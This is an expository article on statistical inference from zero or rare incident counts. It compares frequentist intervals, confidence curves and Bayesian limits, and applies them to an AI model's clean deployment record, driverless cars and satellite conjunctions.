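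Evans and Zheng give an example with two hypotheses and two outcomes. Under hypothesis A, outcome 1 is almost certain and outcome 2 has a probability of 1 in N. Under hypothesis B, each outcome has a probability of one half. If N is 1,000, outcome 2 is 500 times as probable under B as under A, while outcome 1 is only about twice as probable under A as under B. By these ratios, outcome 2 is much stronger evidence for B than outcome 1 is for A. Yet an analyst who always picks the more likely hypothesis is right 99.9% of the time when A is true and only half the time when B is true. The ratios measure how strongly an outcome supports one hypothesis over the other, and the error rates measure how often the analyst picks the wrong one, which is a good reason to print both curves. Evans and Zheng themselves prefer a Bayesian solution.

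### Reading the curves when there are false alarms

The first example in Fraser and colleagues has an expected background of 2 and a count of 3. At a signal of zero the p-value range is 0.677 to 0.857, so the count is slightly above the middle of what background alone would produce. The likelihood is highest at a signal of 1, where the count is only 1.24 times as probable as it is with no signal. The p-value curve also gives the 95% upper limit on the signal, 5.75. The count is therefore compatible with no signal and with a signal of several events. Reporting only the interval from 0 to 5.75 would show that both are possible, but not how well zero fits.

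Their second example, from the Fermilab search, has a count of 27 against a background of 6.7. Background alone would almost never produce so many events. Fraser and colleagues report upper-tail probabilities of 1 to 3 in 100 million, but summing the Poisson formula gives about 0.7 to 3 in a billion. Either way, the p-value curve is almost 1 at a signal of zero, which is strong evidence that the signal is real.

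That calculation treats the background of 6.7 as exact, but the Fermilab team had estimated it with a standard error of 2.1. Fraser and colleagues allow for this error by treating the background as a second Poisson count, from an imaginary calibration run. A run that recorded 10 background events over 1.5 times the exposure would give an estimate about as precise as the team's. This change raises the tail probability at a signal of zero thousands of times, to 2.6 × 10^(−5), or about 1 in 38,000, but the evidence is still strong.

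Reid and Fraser work through a milder case, with the same background and 17 events. The tail probability is 0.00041 if the background is exact and 0.0046 if it is not. They also show that a cruder approximation, which treats the estimated signal as normally distributed, gives 0.0062 even with an exact background, about fifteen times the correct figure.

These corrections rely on approximations, so their coverage needs checking. At a workshop in Banff in 2006, physicists and statisticians arranged a contest in which one participant would invent data and the others would try to recover the signal. Davison and Sartori entered with a p-value function that allowed for uncertainty in both the background and the detector's efficiency (*The Banff Challenge*, 2008). Across 39,700 simulated experiments, its 90% and 99% upper limits had very good coverage, though the 99% limits fell slightly short when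 the signal was small. In the worst setting they found, the nominal 99% limits had 98.2% coverage.

One of their illustrations has a single event in the main measurement, with about 0.3 expected from background. The p-value for no signal is 0.127, which is weak evidence that a signal exists. The 99% upper limit on the signal is 36.5, and the median estimate, where the curve crosses 50%, is 4.97. All three numbers come from one plot. For a continuous measurement, a median estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. For the assistant's record of zero incidents, the upper p-value crosses 50% at a rate of 0.69 in 10 million, somewhat above the 0.4 that Quigley, Revie and Dawson would estimate.

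A curve can also reveal a bad model. When the monitoring tool that raises 3 false alarms on average flags nothing, the ordinary 90% interval is empty. The p-value curve starts at 5% for a signal of zero and falls from there, so a reader can see that no allowed value fits well. Fraser and colleagues extend the likelihood plot below zero, as far as −b, for this purpose. If the likelihood is concentrated below zero, either the model or the background estimate is probably wrong. Davison and Sartori regard even an interval that contains only zero as a sensible frequentist answer, though "galling to the experimenters".

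Feldman and Cousins, by contrast, always return an interval and leave the fit of the model to a separate test. A careful physicist would run that test, but a company under pressure to publish a low incident rate has less reason to. The curve makes the misfit hard to miss, which is therefore an advantage for AI deployments.

### Endpoints without a tail probability

The upper end of a central 90% interval, here 3.00, is the mean at which a count this low has a 5% chance. Fraser and colleagues complain that the ends of a Feldman–Cousins interval have no such fixed meaning. The ranking of counts moves probability from one tail to the other, by an amount that depends on the mean. They find this most disturbing at the lower end, because physicists use that end to decide whether a signal exists.

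The size of the effect is easy to calculate for incident counts with no false alarms. The table's third column is the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true mean is at the lower end. The fourth is the chance of a count at least as low if the true mean is at the upper end.

| Incidents | Feldman–Cousins 90% interval | Tail at the lower end | Tail at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
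| 0 | 0 to 2.44 | none | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.11 to 4.36 | 10% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.53 to 5.91 | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.10 to 7.42 | 10% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 1.47 to 8.60 | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 1.84 to 9.99 | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 2.21 to 11.47 | 2.5% | 6.1% |

After zero incidents, the limit of 2.44 leaves 8.7% in the lower tail, compared with 10% for a one-sided limit and 5% for a central one. A reader who knows only that the interval has 90% confidence would have to redo the calculation to find the 8.7%. The lower end is even less consistent, since it is rejected at the 10% level after three incidents and at the 2.5% level after six.

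Feldman and Cousins promised coverage only for the interval as a whole, not a fixed probability in each tail, and the table is consistent with that. The practical difference is small when the count is zero. The objection matters more for an operator who has recorded several incidents and wants to say how low the rate could be.

Evans and Zheng reach a similar verdict using the likelihood. They argue that any interval that represents evidence must include the values with the highest likelihood before any others. Feldman–Cousins intervals can break this rule. For a measurement of 1.70 with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is 0.06 to 3.66. It excludes a true value of 0.05 and includes 3.65, although the measurement is 1.7 times as probable under 0.05 as under 3.65. Similarly, after one incident with no false alarms, the 90% interval excludes a mean of 0.10 and includes 4.3, although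 one incident is more probable under a mean of 0.10 (9.0% against 5.8%).

The criticism does not apply after zero incidents, because the likelihood falls steadily as the mean rises from zero. Every value in an interval that starts at zero therefore has a higher likelihood than any value outside it. Evans and Zheng also accept coverage as a useful measure of how reliable a procedure is, which they think matters most when someone is designing a study. They object only to reading it as a measure of evidence.

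### Confidence curves near the boundary

Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters*, agree with Fraser and colleagues that physicists should publish a whole curve, but disagree about what to do near zero. Fraser and colleagues let the estimated signal go negative, calculate as if there were no boundary, and then discard the part of the curve below zero. Reiersrud and colleagues build the boundary into the calculation from the start, as Feldman and Cousins did.

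They plot a confidence curve, which shows the two-sided intervals at every level at once. Its height at a given mean is the lowest confidence level at which the interval contains that mean, so a horizontal line at 0.95 cuts off the 95% interval. Without a boundary, the height comes directly from the p-value p:

height = |1 − 2p|

A mean with a p-value of 0.025 or 0.975 therefore has a height of 0.95 and is at one end of the 95% interval.

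To include the boundary, they start from the likelihood ratio statistic

q(μ) = 2{ℓ(μ_best) − ℓ(μ)}

where ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood and μ_best is the best-fitting mean that is not negative. This is the ordering ratio of Feldman and Cousins on a different scale, q = −2 ln R. A large q means that μ fits much worse than the best allowed value. The height of the curve at μ is the probability of a smaller q if μ is the true value, so the analyst needs the distribution of q under every possible μ.

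Far from the boundary and with enough data, q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, as Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. This is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. The result fails at the boundary. Suppose the true signal is zero and the measurement has a normal error. Half the time the measurement is negative, so the best allowed value is zero and q is exactly 0. The other half of the time q follows the chi-square distribution, so its overall distribution is an equal mixture of a spike at zero and that chi-square.

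Between these extremes the distribution depends on δ = μ/σ, the distance from μ to the boundary in standard deviations. When the measurement x is positive, q is the squared distance (x − μ)²/σ². When x is negative, the best allowed value stays at zero, and q grows only in proportion to x, not to its square. Working out the probability of each case gives

F(t) = P(χ² ≤ t) for t < δ²

F(t) = Φ(√t) − Φ(−(t + δ²)/(2δ)) for t ≥ δ²

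where F(t) is the probability that q is at most t, χ² has one degree of freedom, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Reiersrud and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Wu and Neale. Feldman and Cousins obtained the same kind of distribution numerically, one value of μ at a time.

For example, if a measurement is −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the older curve gives an empty interval at 68% confidence, and the corrected one gives 0 to 0.267.

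Their main example is a counting experiment with 20 events against an estimated background of 30 (standard error 1), so the best estimate of the signal is −10. If the background is exactly 30 and there is no signal, the probability of counting 20 or fewer events is about 3.5%, which makes the result unlikely but plausible. The older curve gives an empty interval at every confidence level below 94%. At 95% it gives 0 to 0.26, while the corrected curve gives 0 to 3.77.

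The experiment had recorded too few events to fit the model well, but anyone who read only the older 95% interval would think it had measured the signal very precisely. With 31 or 35 events, the two curves are similar.

Reiersrud and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each of three true signals, 0, 0.5 and 5. Both curves had close to 95% coverage at the 95% level, though the corrected curve covered slightly too often at levels between 50% and 90% when the signal was zero. Coverage could not show which curve was better, so they compared the average width of the intervals, using a measurement with a normal error. The corrected intervals were shorter for true values of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, slightly wider at 0 and 0.25, and the same width at 5.

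Near zero, the older method's intervals are shorter on average because some of them are empty or almost empty. These lower the average width without giving any more information about the signal. Reiersrud and colleagues add that researchers cannot simply rerun an expensive experiment when its interval comes out empty. Similarly, an operator who gets an empty interval cannot rerun five months of deployment.

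But the correction also hides when a count is unusually low for the estimated background. At a signal of zero, the corrected curve has a height of 0.5 whenever the count is at or below that background, so counts of 29 and 20 against a background of 30 give the same height. The older curve would show the difference. An operator who publishes the corrected curve should therefore also publish the probability of so low a count from false alarms alone, which restores the separate check that Feldman and Cousins intended.

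Reiersrud and colleagues also extend the method to two signals at once, which could suit an operator who counts two kinds of incident. When the counts are 20 and 21 and the estimated background is 30 for each, their method avoids the empty 95% region that the older method gives. The distribution of q for two signals has no simple formula, so they provide an exact integral and an approximation from standard functions, which give nearly the same results.

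### The exact curve after zero incidents

None of these formulas applies to a clean record with no false alarms. Reiersrud and colleagues chose a background of 30 so that the counts would be nearly normal. Their method also needs a standard error for the signal. The square of that standard error is (μ + β)²/n + σ_β², where β is the background and σ_β its standard error, and the first term is undefined when n = 0.

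The normal approximation fails because it needs a log-likelihood that curves downwards from a peak, and the curvature determines the standard error. After zero incidents the log-likelihood is −μ, a straight line with no curvature. Applying the ordinary chi-square distribution anyway gives a 90% upper limit of 1.35. A system with a true mean just above 1.35 would have zero incidents 26% of the time, so the supposed 90% interval would miss the true mean at least that often.

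Davison and Sartori have the same problem. Their more accurate formula breaks down when the main count is zero, so they use a simpler one. They call such cases "scientifically uninteresting", which is fair for a physicist hoping to discover a particle, but zero is the most important result for a company hoping to show that its system is safe.

When there are zero incidents, a short program can calculate the Feldman–Cousins p-value exactly for any mean. Plotting this p-value against the mean gives a curve that contains the Feldman–Cousins limits at all confidence levels. The corresponding confidence curve plots 1 minus the p-value.

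| Mean count | Upper p-value (also the likelihood) | Mid-p-value | Feldman–Cousins p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.452 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0034 | 0.0074 |

For 10 million sessions, the first column is also the rate per 10 million. The Feldman–Cousins curve is less smooth than the others. It stays at 1 up to a mean of 0.37, then drops abruptly to 0.75 because a count of one now ranks above zero. Smaller drops follow as counts of two, three and higher overtake zero in turn.

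As with the limits, an operator should choose the Feldman–Cousins curve over the upper p-value if it would want a lower limit after the first incident. The two differ by less than one percentage point for means above 3, but at a mean of 0.3 the upper p-value is 0.74 and the Feldman–Cousins value is 1, so a published plot needs a label identifying the curve.

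## Bayesian limits after no failures

To decide whether to approve a system, a regulator needs the probability that its true incident rate is too high, and none of these curves gives it. If she tolerates at most 1 incident in 5 million sessions, she knows only that a system exactly at that rate would have a clean record 13.5% of the time, not how likely a system with a clean record is to exceed that rate. If approving an unsafe system would do nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one, she should refuse whenever the probability that the system is unsafe is above 10%.

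To calculate it, she needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

Suppose every assistant of this kind is either good, with an incident rate of 1 in 100 million sessions, or bad, with a rate of 2 in 10 million. The chance of a clean record over 10 million sessions is 90% for a good assistant and 13.5% for a bad one. If 1 in 100 assistants is bad, the chance that one with a clean record is bad is 0.15%. If half are bad, that chance is 13%, and if nine in ten are bad, it is 57%. The p-value at the bad rate is 13.5% in all three cases, but she should approve the assistant in the first case and refuse it in the other two.

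A prior also lets her include other evidence, such as tests before release or the records of similar systems. The confidence limits in the previous sections use only the count and the exposure.

### Priors that are meant to express ignorance

An analyst with no other evidence might use a flat prior, which gives every mean count the same weight. After zero incidents the likelihood is e^(−μ), so the posterior density is also e^(−μ), and the probability that the mean is above some value m is

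P(μ > m) = ∫ e^(−μ) dμ from m to infinity = e^(−m)

With a flat prior and no incidents, the posterior probability that the rate is above m equals the p-value at m. The 95% upper limit is again 3.00, and a regulator who accepts the prior can read 13.5% as the probability that the rate is above her threshold. Cowan (2026), in *Bayesian Parameter Estimation*, calls this match a coincidence. The match holds for upper limits after any count, but only if there are no false alarms.

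A flat prior is less neutral than it looks because it treats a mean between 0 and 1 as no more probable than one between 1,000 and 1,001. A uniform prior on the chance of failure in each trial has the same problem. Its mean is one half, so an analyst who applied it to the assistant would expect, before seeing any sessions, that half of them would go wrong. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call the uniform prior questionable for rare events because it pulls estimates upwards.

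*Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) defends the uniform prior. It starts from a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no joint had ever failed. The paper argues that intervals from a uniform prior have exactly the stated coverage on average and the shortest average length. But these averages give equal weight to every failure probability from 0 to 1, hardly any of which are plausible for a pipeline joint.

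Cowan points out that a prior that is flat for one quantity is not flat for another. An analyst could just as well claim ignorance about the average number of sessions between incidents. A flat prior on that number is equivalent to a prior proportional to 1/μ² on the mean count μ, which favours very low rates.

A common compromise is Jeffreys' prior, which gives the same answer whichever scale the analyst uses for the rate. For a Poisson mean μ, it is proportional to 1/√μ. After zero incidents, the 95% limit is 1.92, about a third lower than with the flat prior. This limit does not have 95% coverage, because a system with a true mean just above 1.92 will show zero incidents 14.7% of the time, and the limit will then be too low.

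The prior 1/μ is flat on a logarithmic scale, so it gives a rate between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million the same probability as one between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. This is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know even the rate's order of magnitude. But after zero incidents the posterior would be proportional to e^(−μ)/μ, and the area under that curve near zero is infinite, so there is no proper posterior and no limit. The analyst can exclude means below some tiny value, but that value then determines the limit. The 95% limit is 0.79 if she excludes means below one thousandth and 0.43 if she excludes means below one millionth.

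The limit also depends on whether the operator divides incidents into categories. Suppose the operator counts privacy leaks and dangerous advice separately, finds none of either, and puts a flat prior on each mean. The 95% limit on the total mean is then 4.74. With one flat prior on the total instead, the limit would be 3.00 after no incidents and 4.74 after one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

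These priors all require the analyst to state a probability for every possible rate, and few people have beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst specifies only a few features of the prior, then uses whichever prior with those features gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. They assumed that every mile carries the same independent chance of a fatal accident, though conservative bounds that allow for dependence also exist. Their prior has three features:

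- an engineering goal ε, the death rate that the developers aimed for
- the confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a lowest possible rate, because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre.

Suppose the car then drives n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to know how confident she can be that its death rate is at most p, where p is higher than the goal. The worst prior has only two possible rates. Cars that meet the goal all have a rate of exactly ε, which makes a clean record as improbable as it can be for a good car. Cars that miss the goal all have a rate just above p, which makes them as hard as possible to tell from good ones. Her confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

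θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for the mileage gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND used the classical limit, which is 3.00 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at one hundredth of the human rate and the lowest possible rate at one death in 10^15 miles. The car then needs 69 million miles if prior confidence that it meets the goal is 90%, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%.

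By the same formula, the two methods agree when the prior confidence is about 49%. With 95% prior confidence, the required mileage is zero because the assessor already has the confidence she needs. A regulator therefore needs to examine the prior confidence at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on how many similar systems that underwent similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They note that nobody can yet prove the design of machine-learning software correct, so their argument for high confidence relies on simpler backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop.

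The same method works for the assistant with 10 million clean sessions. If its developers aimed for 1 incident in a billion sessions, the 95% limit is 0.76 in 10 million with 90% prior confidence that they met that goal, and 5.15 in 10 million with 10%. The limit can't fall below the goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

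A single failure greatly changes the miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, as the table shows. The figures for one death follow from Zhao and colleagues' general theorem.

| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

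After a death, the least favourable assumption about good cars is that they are almost perfect, because an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. The required mileage now depends on the lowest possible rate, which had no effect before any deaths. With 43 deaths, showing that the rate is at most 8.72 per billion miles takes 78.9 billion miles under this assumption, compared with 6.40 billion under a flat prior and 6.33 billion under Jeffreys' prior. The last two figures are almost equal because, with 43 deaths, the choice between those priors has little effect.

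Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst case for every purpose. The prior that minimises confidence in a limit does not maximise the expected death rate, so an assessor who reuses it to calculate the worst-case expected death rate will get a figure that is too low.

### Is the p-value curve a probability distribution?

After zero incidents, the upper p-value is 1 at a rate of zero and falls smoothly towards 0 as the rate increases, just as the upper tail of a probability distribution does. A reader could therefore treat the curve as a distribution for the rate without choosing a prior. R. A. Fisher proposed something similar in 1930, and statisticians now call such a curve a confidence distribution. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes* (Hjort and Schweder, 2018) describes it as the frequentist counterpart of the Bayesian posterior.

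When the count is zero, reading the p-value function as a probability distribution for the rate gives three conflicting results, depending on which p-value is used. The lower p-value is 0 for every mean above zero, so it would make the rate certain to be exactly zero. The mid-p-value starts at one half, which would mean a 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero. The upper p-value would make that chance zero.

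Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, objects to the Bayesian version of the distribution. He tests whether statements given 90% probability are true 90% of the time. He takes a measurement with normal error of a quantity that cannot be negative, and gives every allowed value equal prior weight. The posterior gives a lower bound that the true value should exceed with 90% probability, but Fraser shows that it does so less than 90% of the time, whatever the true value. If the true value is zero, it never exceeds the bound, because the posterior puts all its probability above zero and the bound is therefore always positive. The bound from the p-value function is right exactly 90% of the time.

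With a flat prior and no incidents, the posterior probability that the assistant's mean incident count is above 0.051 is 95%. Any incidents would make that probability higher. So if the true mean is 0.01, the analyst will always be at least 95% sure that the mean is above 0.051, which is false.

This error makes an excellent system look worse than it is. With a flat prior, the upper limit errs on the safe side because it equals the classical limit, which has at least 95% coverage. Fraser's objection therefore matters little to a regulator who only wants that limit. It matters more with Jeffreys' prior, whose 95% limit can have coverage as low as 85%.

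Fraser thinks these failures come from treating an invented prior as if it described real frequencies. In *Rejoinder*, Fraser (2011) imagines an oracle who can see the true value in every application. The oracle would find that the confidence bounds are right at their stated rate, but that the posterior bounds are too only if the true values happen to follow the prior.

### False confidence

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) extended the criticism to almost every use of probability to describe an unknown fixed quantity. They had found a practical problem in how satellite operators decide whether to move a satellite to avoid hitting another object.

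An operator estimates how far apart two satellites will pass and how large the error in that estimate may be. The standard method treats the estimate as the centre of a probability distribution for their true separation, and adds up the probability over the small disc of separations that would mean a collision. As the tracking gets worse, the distribution spreads over a larger area, and eventually less of it falls on the disc. Worse data therefore make the satellites look safer, which engineers call probability dilution.

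If the standard error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the calculated probability of safety is at least 99.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Balch and colleagues say that errors this large are typical. Some operators compensate by acting on very small collision probabilities. A NASA team treated any probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. This threshold would detect 91% of head-on collisions if the standard error were ten times the combined radius, 65% if it were 20 times, and none if it were more than about 34 times.

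The false confidence theorem generalises this to any method that describes the unknown by a probability distribution with a bounded density, which includes most posteriors. For every true value, and for any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

The proof uses a small window around the true value. If the window is small enough, the distribution will almost always give it very little probability, so the false statement that the true value lies outside the window gets nearly all the belief. Suppose the assistant's true mean count is 1 and the analyst uses a flat prior. The posterior density is never above 1, so the window from 0.975 to 1.025 gets at most 5% of the probability, and the analyst will always be at least 95% sure that the mean is outside it.

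Nobody needs to know whether the mean lies outside that window, so this example is harmless. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that such false statements always exist but are not always a practical concern. They found the worst cases when an analyst combines several unknowns nonlinearly. In one example, the true product of two unknowns was 10. With one observation of each, the posterior probability that the product lay between 4 and 16 was almost always below one half. An operator who multiplies an uncertain incident rate by an uncertain average harm should check for this problem.

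A limit on a single incident rate is much safer than one in the satellite problem, where the dangerous values form a small disc and uncertainty spreads probability away from it. Any incident rate above the threshold is dangerous, so uncertainty spreads probability into the dangerous range, and less data makes the system look more dangerous, as it should. With a flat prior, the probability that the rate is above 2 in 10 million is 13.5% after 10 million clean sessions and 82% after only 1 million.

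Balch and colleagues conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". They recommend drawing a confidence region around each object's position and moving the satellite whenever the regions overlap. With regions four standard errors wide in every direction, at most 0.23% of close approaches would end in a collision.

They also think the theorem applies to confidence distributions. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) reply that statements about intervals from a properly built confidence distribution are safe. They simulated two satellites that barely collide. As the noise increased, the posterior probability of a miss rose, while the confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of the simulations. In one case with noisy data, the posterior probability of a collision was just under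 5% and the confidence in a collision was 22%.

*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) adds that the theorem does not cover this confidence distribution, because it assigns positive confidence to a distance of exactly zero and so has no bounded density. The assistant's upper p-value curve has no such point mass, so the theorem covers it as a distribution. The curve's upper limits are still valid, but statements about a narrow range of rates are not.

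### The Bayesian reply

Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, rejects Fraser's test, arguing that a Bayesian interval describes what to believe given the data and the prior and was never meant to have correct coverage. Robert accepts a posterior that excludes impossible values, even if this makes coverage incorrect near the boundary.

Coverage alone is also a weak test. Zhang (2011), in another *Discussion* of Fraser's paper, describes a method that ignores the data and randomly reports either every possible value or none. If it reports every value 95% of the time, it has exactly 95% coverage but is useless. Zhang adds that confidence distributions can waste information. For example, Fraser's bounds do not use the true value's lower limit.

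Bayesians can also answer the satellite case. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) prefer p-values to the standard collision probability, but they put the prior chance of a collision in a typical close approach at about 1 in a million. If that is right, an operator who declares every approach 99.5% safe is too cautious on average. The false confidence appears only among the rare approaches that will end in a collision. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a p-value of 10% to 50%, which is common several days before an approach, is not a 10% to 50% probability of collision.

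A frequentist method limits the share of unsafe systems that a regulator approves, while a Bayesian method estimates the share of approved systems that are unsafe. The regulator has good reason to care about both, but she can trust the Bayesian estimate only if her prior resembles the real mix of systems that operators submit.

She could try to estimate that mix from past cases. Carpenter and colleagues did this with data on thousands of close approaches between satellites and other objects, and got a surprisingly small typical miss distance of about 5 kilometres, which they suspect was a numerical artefact. A regulator of AI systems would have far fewer comparable cases, and a new model may not resemble any of them. Fraser advises keeping prior information separate from the analysis of the data, so that anyone can combine the two. After a clean record, the operator only has to publish the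 exposure T, and each regulator can multiply the likelihood e^(−λT) by her own prior.

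## Does the curve say more than one limit?

Fraser and colleagues recommend plotting the likelihood and the p-value for each incident rate λ. After a clean record with no false alarms, both equal e^(−λT), where T is the exposure, so the two curves are identical and a reader needs only T to draw them. A single upper limit gives the same information if the operator states the method and confidence level, because the reader can calculate T from the limit.

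In this simplest case, a curve contains no more evidence than a single limit, so the argument for publishing the curve has to be that people use it better than they use a limit.

### Rebuilding the curve from one limit

Fraser and colleagues report a range of p-values for each mean. The width of the range equals the probability of the observed count, which is the likelihood. After zero incidents the range starts at 0, so its upper end also equals the likelihood. For a mean of zero, the range covers every possible p-value, from 0 to 1. They take such a wide range as a sign that a count of zero contains little information about the mean.

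Suppose the assistant's operator publishes only that there were no incidents and no false alarms, and that the one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.0 incidents in 10 million sessions. The one-sided 95% limit on the mean count is 3.00, so a reader divides 3.00 by the published rate and gets an exposure of 10 million sessions. She can then calculate e^(−λT) for any rate she likes. She can also skip the exposure. If U is a one-sided limit with error probability α, then

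p-value at λ = α^(λ/U)

For other methods and levels, she needs a different number to divide by the published rate:

| Method | 90% limit on the mean count | 95% limit on the mean count |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Feldman–Cousins | 2.44 | 3.09 |
| Central | 3.00 | 3.69 |

Cowan and Lista list the first two rows. The third follows from their general formula, which reduces to −ln(α/2) when the count is zero. In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) compares the main methods on a list of desirable properties and recommends the central method, partly because its p-values are intuitive.

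The highest limit in the table is 60% above the lowest, although both come from the same record, and 3.00 appears twice. If an operator publishes only "at most 3 in 10 million", the exposure could be 7.7 million sessions (one-sided, 90%) or 12.3 million (central, 95%). The p-value for a rate of 2 in 10 million would be 22% in the first case and 8.5% in the second.

The reader also has to know that the count was zero. A one-sided 95% limit of 4.74 in 10 million could come from one incident in 10 million sessions or from none in 6.3 million. For a rate of 2 in 10 million, the p-value is 41% with the first record and 28% with the second. When the count may not be zero, the curve depends on both the count and the exposure, so a single limit can't determine it. If there may be false alarms, the curve depends on a third number as well.

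This would not surprise advocates of a single interval. Feldman and Cousins urge experimenters to publish the ingredients of the calculation so that readers can do it differently or combine the result with others. For a counting experiment, the ingredients are the number of events, the expected background and the factor that converts a count into the quantity of interest. For a clean record with no false alarms, their values are zero, zero and T. Porter says more bluntly that, whatever form physicists give such a result, "we are trying to say that we observed n events".

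Physicists still have good reason to publish whole likelihood functions, because most of their experiments are far more complicated than a count of zero incidents. According to *HS3* (2026), which proposes a common file format for statistical models in particle physics, a workshop in 2000 agreed that experiments should publish their likelihoods alongside their measurements. They now do so routinely, but still not in a consistent form that everyone's software can use, whereas an operator with no incidents can publish its likelihood function in one line of text.

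### Looking up a tolerable rate

A hospital considering the assistant might tolerate 4 incidents in 10 million sessions. From the published 95% limit of 3.0 in 10 million, it can calculate the probability that a system with exactly the tolerable rate would have had no incidents, which is 0.05^(4/3), or 1.8%. So 4 in 10 million is the one-sided upper limit at 98.2% confidence.

With a plot, the hospital could have read off its answer without knowing the formula, but a short table of rates and p-values would be just as good. Fraser and colleagues say that reporting confidence limits at a continuum of levels would improve on a single interval and be mathematically close to their own proposal.

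A curve lets readers choose their own confidence level, but the p-values still depend on the operator's method. At the hospital's tolerable rate, the one-sided p-value is 1.8%, the Feldman–Cousins p-value is 2.1%, and the p-value that matches the central interval is 3.7%. A hospital with a 2% cut-off would accept the assistant using the one-sided curve and reject it using either of the others.

### Combining clean records

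Suppose a second company has run the same assistant for some time, also without incidents, and publishes a 90% Feldman–Cousins limit of 4.88 in 10 million. Averaging the two companies' limits gives 3.94 in 10 million, which is higher than the first company's own limit, even though the second company added only incident-free use.

The right way is to recover the second company's exposure by dividing 2.44 by the published rate, which gives 5 million sessions. Together the companies have 15 million sessions without an incident, and the one-sided 95% limit falls to 2.0 in 10 million. A regulator who tolerates 1 incident in 5 million sessions can now narrowly reject that rate at the 5% level, which she could not have done with either record alone.

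If she has both curves, she can combine them by multiplying their values at each rate. At a rate of 2 in 10 million, the first company's curve is at 13.5% and the second's is at 36.8%, so the combined curve is at 5.0%. Cowan and Lista give the general rule that the log-likelihoods of independent measurements add. After zero incidents the log-likelihood is −λT, where λ is the incident rate and T is the exposure, so adding log-likelihoods means adding exposures.

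Multiplying the p-values is also correct for clean records, because the total can be zero only if both records are clean. It gave the wrong answer when one of two months had an incident, because a total of one can arise from an incident in either month.

Other methods of combining p-values can fail here. Johnson (2020), in *Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power*, describes a common formula that converts each p-value to a position on the normal curve, takes a weighted average and converts back. Johnson says it works well even for data that are not normal. For two records of 10 million sessions each with no incidents, weighted equally, the formula gives a combined p-value of 6.0% at a rate of 2 incidents per 10 million sessions, but the correct value is 1.8%. Porter similarly warns that averaging intervals can cause problems unless the analyst uses the underlying Poisson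 distributions.

The multiplication assumes that both deployments have the same incident rate. If their rates differ, the pooled limit of 2.0 in 10 million still holds for the average rate over all 15 million sessions, but not for each company's rate. The second company's rate could be as high as 6 in 10 million if the first company's were zero.

It also assumes that nobody has picked which records to combine. Suppose ten companies each run the assistant for 10 million sessions, and its true rate is 1 in 10 million. About four of them will have no incidents. If only those four publish, a reader who pools their 40 million clean sessions will calculate a 95% limit of 0.75 in 10 million, which is below the true rate. Porter makes a similar point about p-values. A p-value of 0.001 may be strong evidence against a hypothesis on its own, but it is weak evidence if it is one of a thousand p-values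 spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Evidence between two rates

A correct limit can be of little help in choosing between two particular rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur considers a developer who wants to show that a model produces harmful output for 1 prompt in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Kaur says that halving the harm rate is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim.

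Suppose testers run 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public test set AdvBench, and see no harmful output. A model with the higher rate would pass this test 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio, the first figure divided by the second, is 0.77. A regulator who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower her probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

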